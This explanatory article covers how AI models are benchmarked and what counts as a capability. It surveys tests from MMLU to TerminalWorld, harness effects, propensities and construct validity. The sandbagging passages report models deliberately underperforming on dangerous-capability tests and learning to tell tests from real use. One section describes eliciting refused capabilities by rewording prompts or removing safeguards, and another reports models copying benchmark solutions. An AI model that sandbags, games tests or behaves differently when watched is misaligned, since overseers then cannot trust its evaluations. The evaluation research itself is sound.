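# What counts as capability in AI models: broad knowledge, creative writing and the completion of multistep tasks

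## How AI models are tested

AI evaluation means giving an AI model tasks under stated conditions and scoring what it produces. Developers publish scores when they release a model, independent testers run many of the same tests, and buyers consult both sets of results. Any of them may use the results to call one model "more capable" than another, but they can mean that it knows more, that it writes better, or that it finishes long jobs without supervision. Each meaning has its own tests, which differ in what they record.

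### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts well. According to *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), the models of that time were trained on text that included all of Wikipedia, thousands of books and numerous websites. This stage is called pretraining, and most of the facts that a model can state without looking them up come from it.

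A freshly pretrained model continues text, and that is all it does. Type in a question and it may add four more questions, since on many web pages one question follows another. Post-training is the further training that turns such a model into an assistant or an agent, and it can change results a great deal without making the model any bigger. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, took existing Qwen3 models and trained them on recorded attempts at tasks in a terminal, the text window where a user types commands to a computer. A stronger model had produced the attempts. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 such tasks, the version with 32 billion weights went from 3.4 percent solved to 27.4 percent. Oddly, it helped to leave the failures in. With one portion of the data, the smallest model reached 12.4 percent after training on every attempt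 and 5.1 percent after training on the successful ones alone. (The filter also threw away two thirds of the data, so the failures may deserve less credit than that gap suggests.)

Even after post-training, a model only produces text. To act on anything, it needs a harness, the software that provides its tools and memory and sets its turn limit. Terminus 2, the harness that Pi and colleagues used, sends the model the current contents of the terminal. The model replies in a fixed format with an analysis, a plan, the commands to type and a note on whether the task is complete. The harness then types the commands and sends back the updated screen. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of a terminal agent on this loop of actions and observations, in which the machine keeps every change from earlier commands.

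An agent's score measures the model and the harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. In *TerminalWorld*, Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the same 200 terminal tasks in four harnesses, and it solved between 45.0 and 62.5 percent of them, depending on the harness. Much of that spread came from setup failures. On 43 of the tasks, the run with the lowest-scoring harness broke down before the agent could start, mostly because the harness would not install on old operating systems. When such breakdowns are excluded, the range shrinks to between 57.3 and 64.8 percent, which is still about twice the gap between second and sixth place among the eight models that Chu and colleagues compared in a single harness.

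### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. A model's score depends on the tasks, the test conditions, the scoring rule and how the results are combined, and changing any of these can raise or lower the model's ranking.

One example is MMLU, a test that Hendrycks and colleagues published. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from practice exams and other free material. Some need only school arithmetic, while one requires the model to work out from a surgical patient's blood results which vessel the surgeon damaged. The model gets no tools and sees up to five solved examples before each question. Whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability counts as its answer. The results are then combined into one percentage, which hides large differences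 between subjects. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, averaged 43.9 percent, but it scored 69 percent on US foreign policy and 26 percent, about the level of chance, on college chemistry. Some publishers go further and merge several benchmarks into a composite index.

A model's benchmark score depends partly on the test conditions. Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, tested an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The model averaged 55 percent over 16 runs, compared with a published score of 65 percent. Epoch AI could not trace the difference, because those who run benchmarks often do not report their prompts and settings. The scoring rule can matter just as much. On the same questions, a few models scored 13 to 15 percent, below the 25 percent expected from blind guessing, because the rule gave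 no points for an answer in the wrong format. Their scores therefore reflected how well they followed the format at least as much as how well they knew science.

The two examples below show how an exam question differs from an agentic task, which a model completes through many actions with tools. The first is a high school mathematics question from MMLU, and the second is a task from TerminalWorld.

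| | Multiple-choice question | Terminal task |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Say how many numbers there are in the list that runs 25, 26 and so on up to 100 | Extract login credentials from a file of recorded network traffic |
| What the model can do | Choose among (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23 | Type any commands, read the output and try again, on an isolated machine with no internet access |
| What counts as success | B is the most probable letter | A program finds the required result in place at the end |
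| What doing nothing useful earns | One point in four, by guessing | Nothing |
| What the score records | The share of questions with the right letter | The share of tasks with the right final state |

A correct answer to a multiple-choice question gets the same score whether it came from sound reasoning or luck. The model's confidence doesn't reliably show which it was. Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-3's average confidence in a subject could differ from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points.

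The terminal score also ignores the route an agent takes. Chu and colleagues built the network task from a recorded session in which a person used a tool called ettercap. The agents passed using a different tool and some Python code. An agent's report about its own work doesn't affect the score either. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the grader checks whether the reservation exists in the database. But a pass-or-fail check also doesn't distinguish between failures. On one build task, an agent typed `make -f Makefile-v5` instead of `make build-v5` and scored zero, the same as an agent that had done nothing. Chu and colleagues judged that in 66.4 percent of failed attempts, the approach was reasonable but the final state was wrong in some detail that mattered.

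Many tasks, such as writing a short story or an apology to an angry customer, have neither a correct multiple-choice answer nor a final state that a program can check. For these, testers often use a judge model, a language model that grades the output of other models. MT-Bench, a test of conversation, is a simple example. In the version that *SafeTuneBed* (2025) describes, the small OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini reads each prompt and reply, then gives the reply 1 to 10 points for helpfulness, relevance and coherence. The final score is the average over all prompts. Anthropic seems right that judge models can grade open-ended answers in bulk, but that they can give the same reply different grades on different runs and need to be calibrated against human graders.

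### From exam questions to finished work

Hendrycks and colleagues created MMLU because earlier tests had become saturated, meaning that the best models scored so high that the tests no longer separated them. Models passed the human level on GLUE, a set of language exercises from 2018, within a year, and its harder successor lasted about as long. MMLU tests subjects that people have to study. Untrained crowd workers scored 34.5 percent, and the researchers put expert level at roughly 89.8 percent, partly by educated guess. GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, which left plenty of room for improvement.

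Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, thought that tests of this type missed most of what people do with a chatbot. Real requests are open-ended, and many have no single right answer. Fixed question sets also suffer from contamination, which means that test questions or answers are in a model's training data, because anything on the public web may end up there. So in April 2023 they opened a website where the public compares models. A visitor types any prompt and gets two answers side by side from unnamed models. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can then vote that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The names appear only after the vote. By January 2024 about 90,000 people had cast about 240,000 votes, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above 3 million.

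To get from votes to a ranking, Chiang and colleagues fit a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every AI model a score, a for model A and b for model B, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Equal scores mean an even chance of winning, and a lead of one unit means that the higher-scoring model should win about 73 percent of the time. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. An Arena score rates a model relative to its rivals and does not count correct answers. Chiang and colleagues compared the votes with those of expert raters and found good agreement. Still, a vote records which answer a visitor preferred, whether or not the visitor could tell if it was true.

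*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can finish a real programming task. The researchers collected about 90,000 code changes from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and kept the 2,294 that had resolved a reported issue and came with usable tests. The model gets the issue report and the code from before the fix, and has to write its own change. It succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the others still do. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96 percent of the issues, and only 4.8 percent when the researchers gave it the files that the human fix had edited. It had to write each change in one go, without an agent's loop.

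Successors to SWE-bench followed quickly. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) lists versions for Java and other languages, for issues that include images, and for longer jobs, among them SWE-bench Pro and SWE-Lancer. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 with the help of software engineers, became the standard version in release announcements. According to Anthropic, scores on it rose from 40 percent to over 80 percent in a year.

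Then progress slowed, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the test. One reason was contamination. Given only a problem's identification number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote out details of the problem and the original fix, including line numbers. The other reason was flawed tests. Engineers examined 138 problems that an OpenAI model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, such as a test that required a function name the problem description never mentions. Such flaws can cause a benchmark to saturate well below 100 percent.

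OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, and estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Models can score above 70 percent despite this because only some of the broken tasks have tests so strict that they reject good solutions, while others have tests so thin that incomplete solutions pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own change histories. This inflates scores in the same way as contamination, although strictly speaking that term applies to answers in the training data, and these were in the test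 environment.

Besides leaking or being faulty, tests can become too easy. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes how reasoning used to be tested, with text-only tasks that had easily graded answers and that human experts could do within several hours but models could not. By May 2026, models could do such tasks too. GPQA, the emblematic example, lasted relatively long. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, dates its creation to the end of 2023 and its saturation to about two years later. He reasonably adds that a saturated test is still informative because it shows that models can do at least what it tests.

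Epoch AI advises testers to give up at least one of these features: text-only questions, short tasks, answers that are easy to grade, and the requirement that experts do better than models. Testers can add pictures. When Epoch AI's staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and had models match each part to its first step in the manual, the top models scored around 40 percent. Tasks can also be much longer. In MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, a model rebuilds an existing program from its documentation and from trying out a working copy, without seeing the source code. Models have rebuilt one program whose original version has about 16,000 lines. Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark, guesses that this would take an unaided engineer several weeks, though nobody has timed one. Human working time is also the unit of the "time horizon", a common measure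 of how long a task a model can complete. Testers can also accept answers that are hard to grade and use judges from a field that already has them. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, marked AI solutions. *DSArena* (2026) similarly uses public votes to compare complete data-science reports. Finally, testers can drop the requirement that experts do better and set mathematical problems that nobody has solved. All of these approaches take more time and money than a list of exam questions.

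Models can also rank differently on different tests. Chu and colleagues compared eight models' scores on TerminalWorld with their published scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led on Terminal-Bench with 82.7 percent but came sixth on TerminalWorld with 53.5 percent. Some of that difference must come from the test conditions, because the published score used a different harness and a higher reasoning setting, and eight models is a small sample. Still, both benchmarks test the same kind of work in a terminal. Exams, public votes and program repair tasks have much less in common, and a model can lead on one and trail on another, which makes it unclear which model is more capable.

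## What it means to say that a model has a capability

A benchmark score records a model's performance on a particular occasion. A capability is what the model can reliably do when given a task under stated conditions, so calling a model capable also makes a claim about other occasions. Performance and capability often differ. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored ten points lower on GPQA Diamond in Epoch AI's test than in the published result, but it would be odd to say that it knew less science in Epoch AI's test.

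Cognitive scientists have long drawn this distinction for people, calling the two sides competence and performance. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, adapt it to machines: performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other, as when a student passes by cheating or a competent student panics and fails. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers who study language models mostly guard against crediting a model with competence it lacks, looking for other explanations when it succeeds but taking its failures at face value.

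One example concerns sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, where a verb has to agree with a subject many words back. Lakretz and colleagues found that people handled these sentences better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few solved examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

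Those solved examples are a simple form of elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget or further training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which nine countries and the European Union develop testing methods, describes two elicitation mistakes in its guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A tester who does too little elicitation underestimates the model, while one who keeps adjusting the prompt until it happens to suit the test questions gets a score that is too high. As a remedy, the guidance suggests splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions to experiment with, another 70 to 80 percent for tuning the prompt and settings, and the rest, which the tester has not looked at beforehand, for computing the reported score.

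### How a propensity differs from a capability

A propensity is what a model tends to do when left to choose. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that it needs different mathematics, because more of a capability always helps, while a model can have too much of a propensity or too little. For capabilities they use a standard formula from educational testing:

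P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. (Chatbot Arena's ratings use the same curve, with a rival model in place of the question.)

For propensities, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues multiply two such curves, one that rises once there is enough of the propensity and one that falls once there is too much. They rescale the product to peak at 1 in the middle of the acceptable range. One of their questions offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30 and a 1 percent chance of $500. The second option is worth $15 on average, while the others are worth $10 and $5. An overcautious model takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the 1 percent chance of $500, so both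 get the question wrong even if their arithmetic is perfect.

The researchers measured such tendencies with multiple-choice questions so easy that ability would hardly affect the result. The questions covered four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, extraversion, and readiness to answer without knowing. The researchers then pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks, and propensities and capabilities together predicted success better than either did alone. So an ordinary benchmark score can rise or fall without any change in what the model can do.

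The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also distinguishes capabilities from propensities. According to a summary by the law firm BCLP, the code classes a model's capacity for cyberattacks as a capability and its misalignment with human intent as a propensity, and treats both as sources of risk.

### The conditional analysis

The philosophers Harding and Sharadin give the most careful account of when a tester should conclude that a model has a capability, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They begin with a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If he gets one vase right, he may have been lucky, so he has to succeed reliably. If he gets some wrong in a badly lit room, he may still have the ability. And if he gets every vase right, his success may still be a coincidence, because he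 may have memorised these particular vases or be sorting them by condition in a batch where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones.

Harding and Sharadin think that most AI researchers work with a simpler definition, on which a model can do X if there are some conditions in which it reliably does X. That takes care of luck and bad lighting, but it lets the coincidences through. So they add a condition about trying. First the tester has to turn X into a test, with a range of queries and a rule for what counts as success on each. The definition then runs as follows:

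A model can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds in doing X across the queries whenever the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

The background conditions include the prompt, the tools, and the way the software picks each word from the model's probabilities. "Trying" is shorthand for the clause about explanation, and Harding and Sharadin don't assume that a model wants or intends anything. In the behavioural test they propose for trying, the output should change when the tester changes something that matters to X and stay the same when the tester changes something that doesn't.

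Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" If the prompt had begun by telling the model to output 57 whatever the question, the answer would still be right, but it would not change with the numbers, so it would not be evidence that the model is adding.

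To apply this definition, a tester runs many queries under several sets of background conditions, discards the outputs that don't count as attempts by a test chosen in advance, and checks how often the remaining attempts succeed. The model has the capability if and only if its attempts succeed reliably under at least one set of conditions.

Researchers were already doing something close to this. BERT, a Google language model from 2018, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. McCoy and colleagues suspected that it was using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. They wrote examples on which the shortcuts would give the wrong answer, and BERT's performance dropped. On the conditional analysis, most of BERT's earlier right answers were attempts at something other than inference.

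The definition has some weaknesses. It sets no number for "reliably". Harding and Sharadin also concede that for some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input matters, so the second half of their test can't be applied. And it is much harder to show that a model lacks a capability than that it has one, because one good set of conditions is enough to show that it does, but a tester would have to rule out every untried prompt and setting to show that it doesn't.

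### Four hard cases

Post-training teaches most assistants to decline certain requests, for example to write hate speech. A refusal is not an attempt, so the tester discards it, and the model still has the capability. Harding and Sharadin think models usually keep their capabilities when developers train them on human ratings of their answers. Such training changes the model much less than earlier training does, a small amount of further training easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. It changes how often the model tries, which is a propensity.

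To measure the capability, a tester therefore has to find conditions in which the model attempts the task. That may mean rewording the request, running a version without safeguards or training the model slightly. The International Network asks testers to record whether safeguards were on and how they tried to get past them. If a benchmark marks refusals as wrong, its score reflects both ability and willingness, and two models with the same knowledge can get very different scores.

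Harding and Sharadin raise a problem for their own view. If the training worked so well that no prompt could ever get the model to attempt hate speech, most people would say that the model had lost the ability, yet it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers face the same problem with human abilities, and one fix is to say that a model can do X only if some action is open to it that would typically lead to its doing X if it tried that action. For a language model, an action is open to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out. I think this fix works, but it brings some propensity back into the definition of capability.

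Models sometimes underperform on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. According to Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), a blog's summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, researchers told models that a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities might lead to restrictions, and some of the models then deliberately did worse. Under the definition, a deliberately failing answer doesn't count against the capability, just as a refusal doesn't, because it is not an attempt at the task.

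A tester can see a refusal but may not notice a deliberate mistake, and the behavioural test can miss it too. For example, a model might work out every sum correctly and then add one. It answers 58 to 23 + 34, and 59 when 23 becomes 24. When the tester rewords the original question, it still answers 58. It passes both parts of the test, so the tester records that the model honestly tried to add and failed every time. The definition still holds, because "adding one to the right answer" explains the outputs better than "adding", but the tester has to think of that explanation first.

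One way to catch such a model is to vary something irrelevant to addition, such as the announced consequences of a high score. If the score changes with the consequences, the low score did not come from a real attempt. This method fails when a model underperforms in anything that resembles a test, whatever consequences the prompt announces. That is a practical worry, since Fattahi (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists among the report's findings that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use. The tester can then try light further training. If a model succeeds after far less training than it originally received, Harding and Sharadin take this as indirect evidence that it already had the ability. The European code, as quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), requires signatories to use elicitation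 methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and it includes further training among its examples.

A model that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts lacks the capability under those conditions, provided all hundred were real attempts. Harding and Sharadin explain why with an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every word at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a correct proof or a good sonnet, so a definition that credited it with the capability to produce all of them would be useless. BCLP's summary of the European code lists a lack of reliability among the propensities, but this example is a good reason to include reliability in the definition of capability.

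Before concluding that the model lacks the capability, the tester should read the other 99 outputs. If they were refusals, the model succeeded on its only attempt, which is weak evidence of capability, but not evidence of inability. If they were real attempts, the model may do better under different conditions. For instance, asking a model to reason step by step before it answers often makes its attempts more likely to succeed. The tester should also check whether the 100 outputs responded to one question or to 100 different ones, because a model that always solves the same question and never any other may have memorised the answer.

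The reliability required of a model depends on what is at stake. A model that can fill in a tax return only once in a hundred attempts is no use to someone who needs one done. For a harmful capability, Harding and Sharadin allow that a single success in any situation may be cause for concern. The usual measures of repeated success differ in whether they require reliable success or just one success, so a tester should choose a measure before seeing the results.

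**A model that succeeds only with a better harness.** The definition requires some set of background conditions, and the harness is one of them, so the model has the capability. On this view, the best of Claude Opus 4.7's four results on TerminalWorld, one for each harness, is the one relevant to what the model can do. Testers would have to search for the best harness for each model separately, an approach that Harding and Sharadin defend. Using the same harness for every model is not necessarily fairer, because it can hold one model back more than another, just as a dim room would handicap a vase expert with weaker eyes more than one with stronger eyes.

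### Whether the capability belongs to the model or to the model plus harness

The last case raises the question of what counts as "the model". Harding and Sharadin define it as the core function that takes a list of text fragments and scores every possible next one. They treat everything around that function, including hidden instructions, content filters and tools, as background conditions. They call this choice largely a matter of convention, and their rule is that whatever stays fixed in every evaluation can count as part of the model. When the surrounding software becomes complex enough, they would treat the whole system as a new model.

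Taken literally, Harding and Sharadin's definition is generous, because it counts a model with a calculator as able to multiply ten-digit numbers. The model multiplies them reliably, and its answers count as attempts because they change with the numbers and not with the wording. Harding and Sharadin do exclude rigged conditions, such as a prompt that contains the answer, because a model that repeats the prompt is not trying to do the task. This does not exclude the calculator, since a model that uses one is trying to do the task.

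A debate that Millière and Rathkopf describe suggests a better way to separate fair aids from unfair ones, which is to ask whether the aid does the task being tested. Researchers gave language models puzzles in which ABC turns into ABE and the model has to change another string of letters in the same way. The models did well, but their performance fell when other researchers shuffled the alphabet. Defenders of the models replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in a list, which the models did badly without a tool for running code. A counting tool is fair if the claim is that a model can draw analogies, but not if the claim is that it can count, because the tool would then do the counting for it. Likewise, a calculator is fair in a test of reasoning about word problems but not in a test of arithmetic.

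This line is easy to apply to sums but hard to apply to agentic tasks. On a long job in a terminal, keeping track of earlier steps is part of the work, and a harness with a good memory system does some of it for the model. Nobody can say exactly how much of a TerminalWorld score is due to the model and how much to the harness. The safest claim is that a particular model solves a certain share of the tasks when run in a particular harness.

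Buyers get a model together with the software around it. Harding and Sharadin separate a general capability from a capability in a particular deployment. A model behind a perfect content filter could keep its general capability to produce hate speech, while the product that customers use would lack it. A model may also have a capability in its developer's test harness that no customer can use.

### When a score is evidence of a capability

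The test itself can also be questioned. If all of Kevin's vases had come from the Yuan dynasty, his success would be evidence about Ming vases only if the two kinds were similar enough. Psychologists call this the problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The "construct" is what the test is meant to measure, such as intelligence or reasoning, which nobody can observe directly. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts of what validity requires. The accounts differ considerably on what someone must do to support the claim that a benchmark measures reasoning.

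The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends the causal account, under which the claim is true if reasoning is a real attribute of the models and differences in it cause the differences in their scores. To support the claim, a researcher would have to find the mechanism for reasoning inside the models. Freiesleben thinks this requirement is too demanding at present. Researchers have found internal mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling where Paris is or adding numbers, but none for reasoning in general.

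The inferential account, which goes back to Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, evaluates the conclusions people draw from a test rather than the test itself. If a company picks a model to fill in tax forms because of its reasoning score, the researcher has to show that the score supports that decision, with evidence about tax forms and the consequences of mistakes. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) similarly have testers state the exact claim before they collect evidence for it. The approach is practical and requires no view about what goes on inside a model. Freiesleben objects that it gives researchers little guidance on what reasoning is, and so on what a test of it should contain. Even Kane accepts that abstract constructs need some underlying theory.

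The nomological account supplies such a theory. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed it in 1955, and its name comes from the Greek word for law. Under this account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in a network of lawlike relations to other constructs and to observable things. Freiesleben illustrates this with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. In that theory, reasoning is one of several broad abilities, such as working memory, and consists of narrower tasks such as continuing a number sequence, judging a syllogism and planning.

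A researcher who follows this account writes down the network before building the benchmark. Each narrow task gets its own test, with representative questions that are not in the models' training data. Two independent tests of number sequences should agree. The reasoning score is a weighted average of the task scores. Across many models, it should correlate with scores for working memory, which the theory links to reasoning, and be unrelated to scores for emotional intelligence. If this pattern appears, the benchmark measures reasoning, relative to that network. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts these two statistical checks for 56 existing benchmarks.

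Freiesleben prefers this account because it defines "reasoning" without requiring anyone to find reasoning inside a model. He adds that it works better for language models than for people, because psychologists struggle to put the same volunteers through dozens of tests, while a researcher can run one model through as many as the budget allows.

Borsboom replies that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Two scores can correlate across models for reasons unrelated to the construct, for example because larger companies' models do better on everything. Freiesleben offers the partial answer that if a real cause exists, it should produce such correlations, so finding them is at least necessary.

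Freiesleben raises a harder objection to his own account. Its network of related abilities comes from research on people, and abilities may be related differently in language models. Some studies suggest that models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the human theory doesn't predict. Either one of the tests is bad or the theory doesn't fit language models, and the account has no rule for deciding which. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because benchmark design is still immature. He defends starting from the human theory because people who hear that a model can reason will take the word in its human sense. That policy is sensible for now, but while researchers follow it, a real difference between models and people will look like a faulty test.

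### What benchmark papers offer as evidence

Few published benchmarks meet the demands of any of these accounts. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed benchmarks from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They started with 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose title or abstract mentioned both a benchmark and language models. They narrowed these to 522 using a small OpenAI model, which they had first checked against human decisions on 50 papers, and 29 expert reviewers then selected 445. For each paper, the reviewers answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its creators made.

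| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that the benchmark is a valid measure of it | 53.4% |
| A comparison with other benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| A comparison with human results | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results | 16.0% |

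Of the definitions counted in the first figure, 47.8 percent were of something contested, such as harmlessness, so only about two papers in five gave a widely agreed definition. The 53.4 percent includes every paper that offered evidence of validity, whether or not the evidence was any good, so it is an upper limit on the share with good evidence. The 35.2 percent is probably the most relevant figure for the nomological account, which requires researchers to check a benchmark's scores against those of related benchmarks. About two thirds of the papers made no such comparison.

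The 16.0 percent matters most for rankings. A model that solves 55 percent of 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. On TerminalWorld, which has 200 tasks, the gap between second and sixth place was only about that large, so some of the order could be down to chance. (Because all the models attempt the same tasks, a task-by-task comparison would reduce the uncertainty somewhat.)

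The review's shares are approximate because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, averaging 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also note that a review of conference papers misses benchmarks that companies release without peer review. In *When high scores don't mean high intelligence*, four of the researchers attribute the poor results partly to the subject matter. Within a decade, the field went from testing whether programs could recognise handwritten digits to testing for "reasoning", and its methods have yet to catch up.

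They make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define what the benchmark measures and what it leaves out, and test component skills separately.
2. Measure only that. If answers have to be in a strict format, find out separately whether the models can produce the format.
3. Choose tasks that represent the whole area. Questions from an exam that bans calculators use convenient numbers, so they don't predict how a model will do with awkward ones.
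4. When reusing an older set of questions, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by checking for it and keeping some questions private.
6. Report the uncertainty of scores and use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the wrong answers to see whether models fail for lack of the ability in question or for some other reason.
8. Justify each step from the abstract ability to the final score.

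Official testing guidance has begun to incorporate this. The International Network repeats several items from the checklist almost word for word, although NIST, the American standards agency, judged in its 2026 *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge."

Bean and colleagues apply their list to GSM8K, a widely used set of grade school mathematics word problems. The benchmark does well on several points. Its creators said what it was for, wrote new questions, and reported how much scores varied between runs. They also gave their own model a calculator, because slips in arithmetic could hide good reasoning. Bean and colleagues would have built the calculator into the benchmark so that every tester used one. But the creators did not hold back any questions or analyse the errors. Models later did markedly worse on a fresh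 set of similar problems, which suggests that contamination had raised their scores. Bean and colleagues accept GSM8K as a generally valid measure of performance on grade school mathematics. They are more doubtful about citing it as a measure of logical reasoning, because its creators never showed how the two are related.

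## Breadth of knowledge

A model has broad knowledge if it can correctly state many facts from many fields. The facts it can state without looking them up are called parametric knowledge because training stores them in the model's parameters, or weights.

Tests of knowledge usually measure more than stored facts. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report by the Russian search company Yandex, includes the question "Which city gave the jalapeño pepper its name?" The answer is Xalapa, in Mexico, and the question tests hardly anything but recall. Yandex also asks models to put the capybara, guinea pig, mara and rock cavy in order of size. A model that gets the order wrong may lack a fact or may have compared the sizes badly, so this question tests both recall and reasoning. Recognising a gap in its knowledge is a separate ability, since a model that has never come across Xalapa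 can either say that it doesn't know or make up a city.

### What the main tests measure

MMLU mixes recall with reasoning and gives no credit for admitting ignorance, because one of the four answer letters always counts as the model's answer. It is now mainly of historical interest. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) reports that models answer more than 90 percent of its questions correctly.

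GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, depends more on reasoning. It is also multiple choice, so guessing can raise scores here too. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, the hardest portion, from its composite index in September because the best models had saturated it.

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has short factual questions with one answer each, and its grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) applies a modified version of this grading to 2,104 harder questions with answers in Wikipedia. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best, with 76.4 percent right. OpenAI's o3 got slightly more right than GPT-5 (57.0 percent against 55.7), but GPT-5 declined 13.3 percent of the questions and o3 only 1.9 percent. GPT-5 was therefore right more often when it did answer (64.3 percent against 58.2).

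Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 specialists. Epoch AI describes the questions as too specialised to answer with a quick internet search. Scale AI, which created the exam with the Center for AI Safety, intends it to test both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge, so readers can't tell from a low overall score which of them a model lacks. A revised version, HLE-Diamond, has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and Artificial Analysis reports a score for each half.

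| Test | Stored facts | Reasoning over facts | Knowing what it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Yes | Yes, in many subjects | No |
| GPQA | Yes | Yes, heavily | No |
| SimpleQA | Yes | Hardly | Yes, by counting declined questions |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Yes | Yes | Partly, by asking how confident the model is |
| AA-Omniscience | Yes | Hardly | Yes, by scoring wrong answers separately |

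### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience*, by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis (2025), introduced a test that scores knowledge and guessing separately. The current version, which Artificial Analysis released in October 2026, has 3,000 open questions on 42 topics in business, the humanities and social sciences, health, law, software engineering and science.

For the original version, a program built on GPT-5 took facts from authoritative sources and turned them into questions. It rewrote vague questions, so that "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers also tried the questions on leading models to make sure the final set was hard enough.

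The model has no tools during the test. It is told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. A judge model then puts each reply into one of four groups. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as not attempted.

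Two scores come out of this:

accuracy = correct / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

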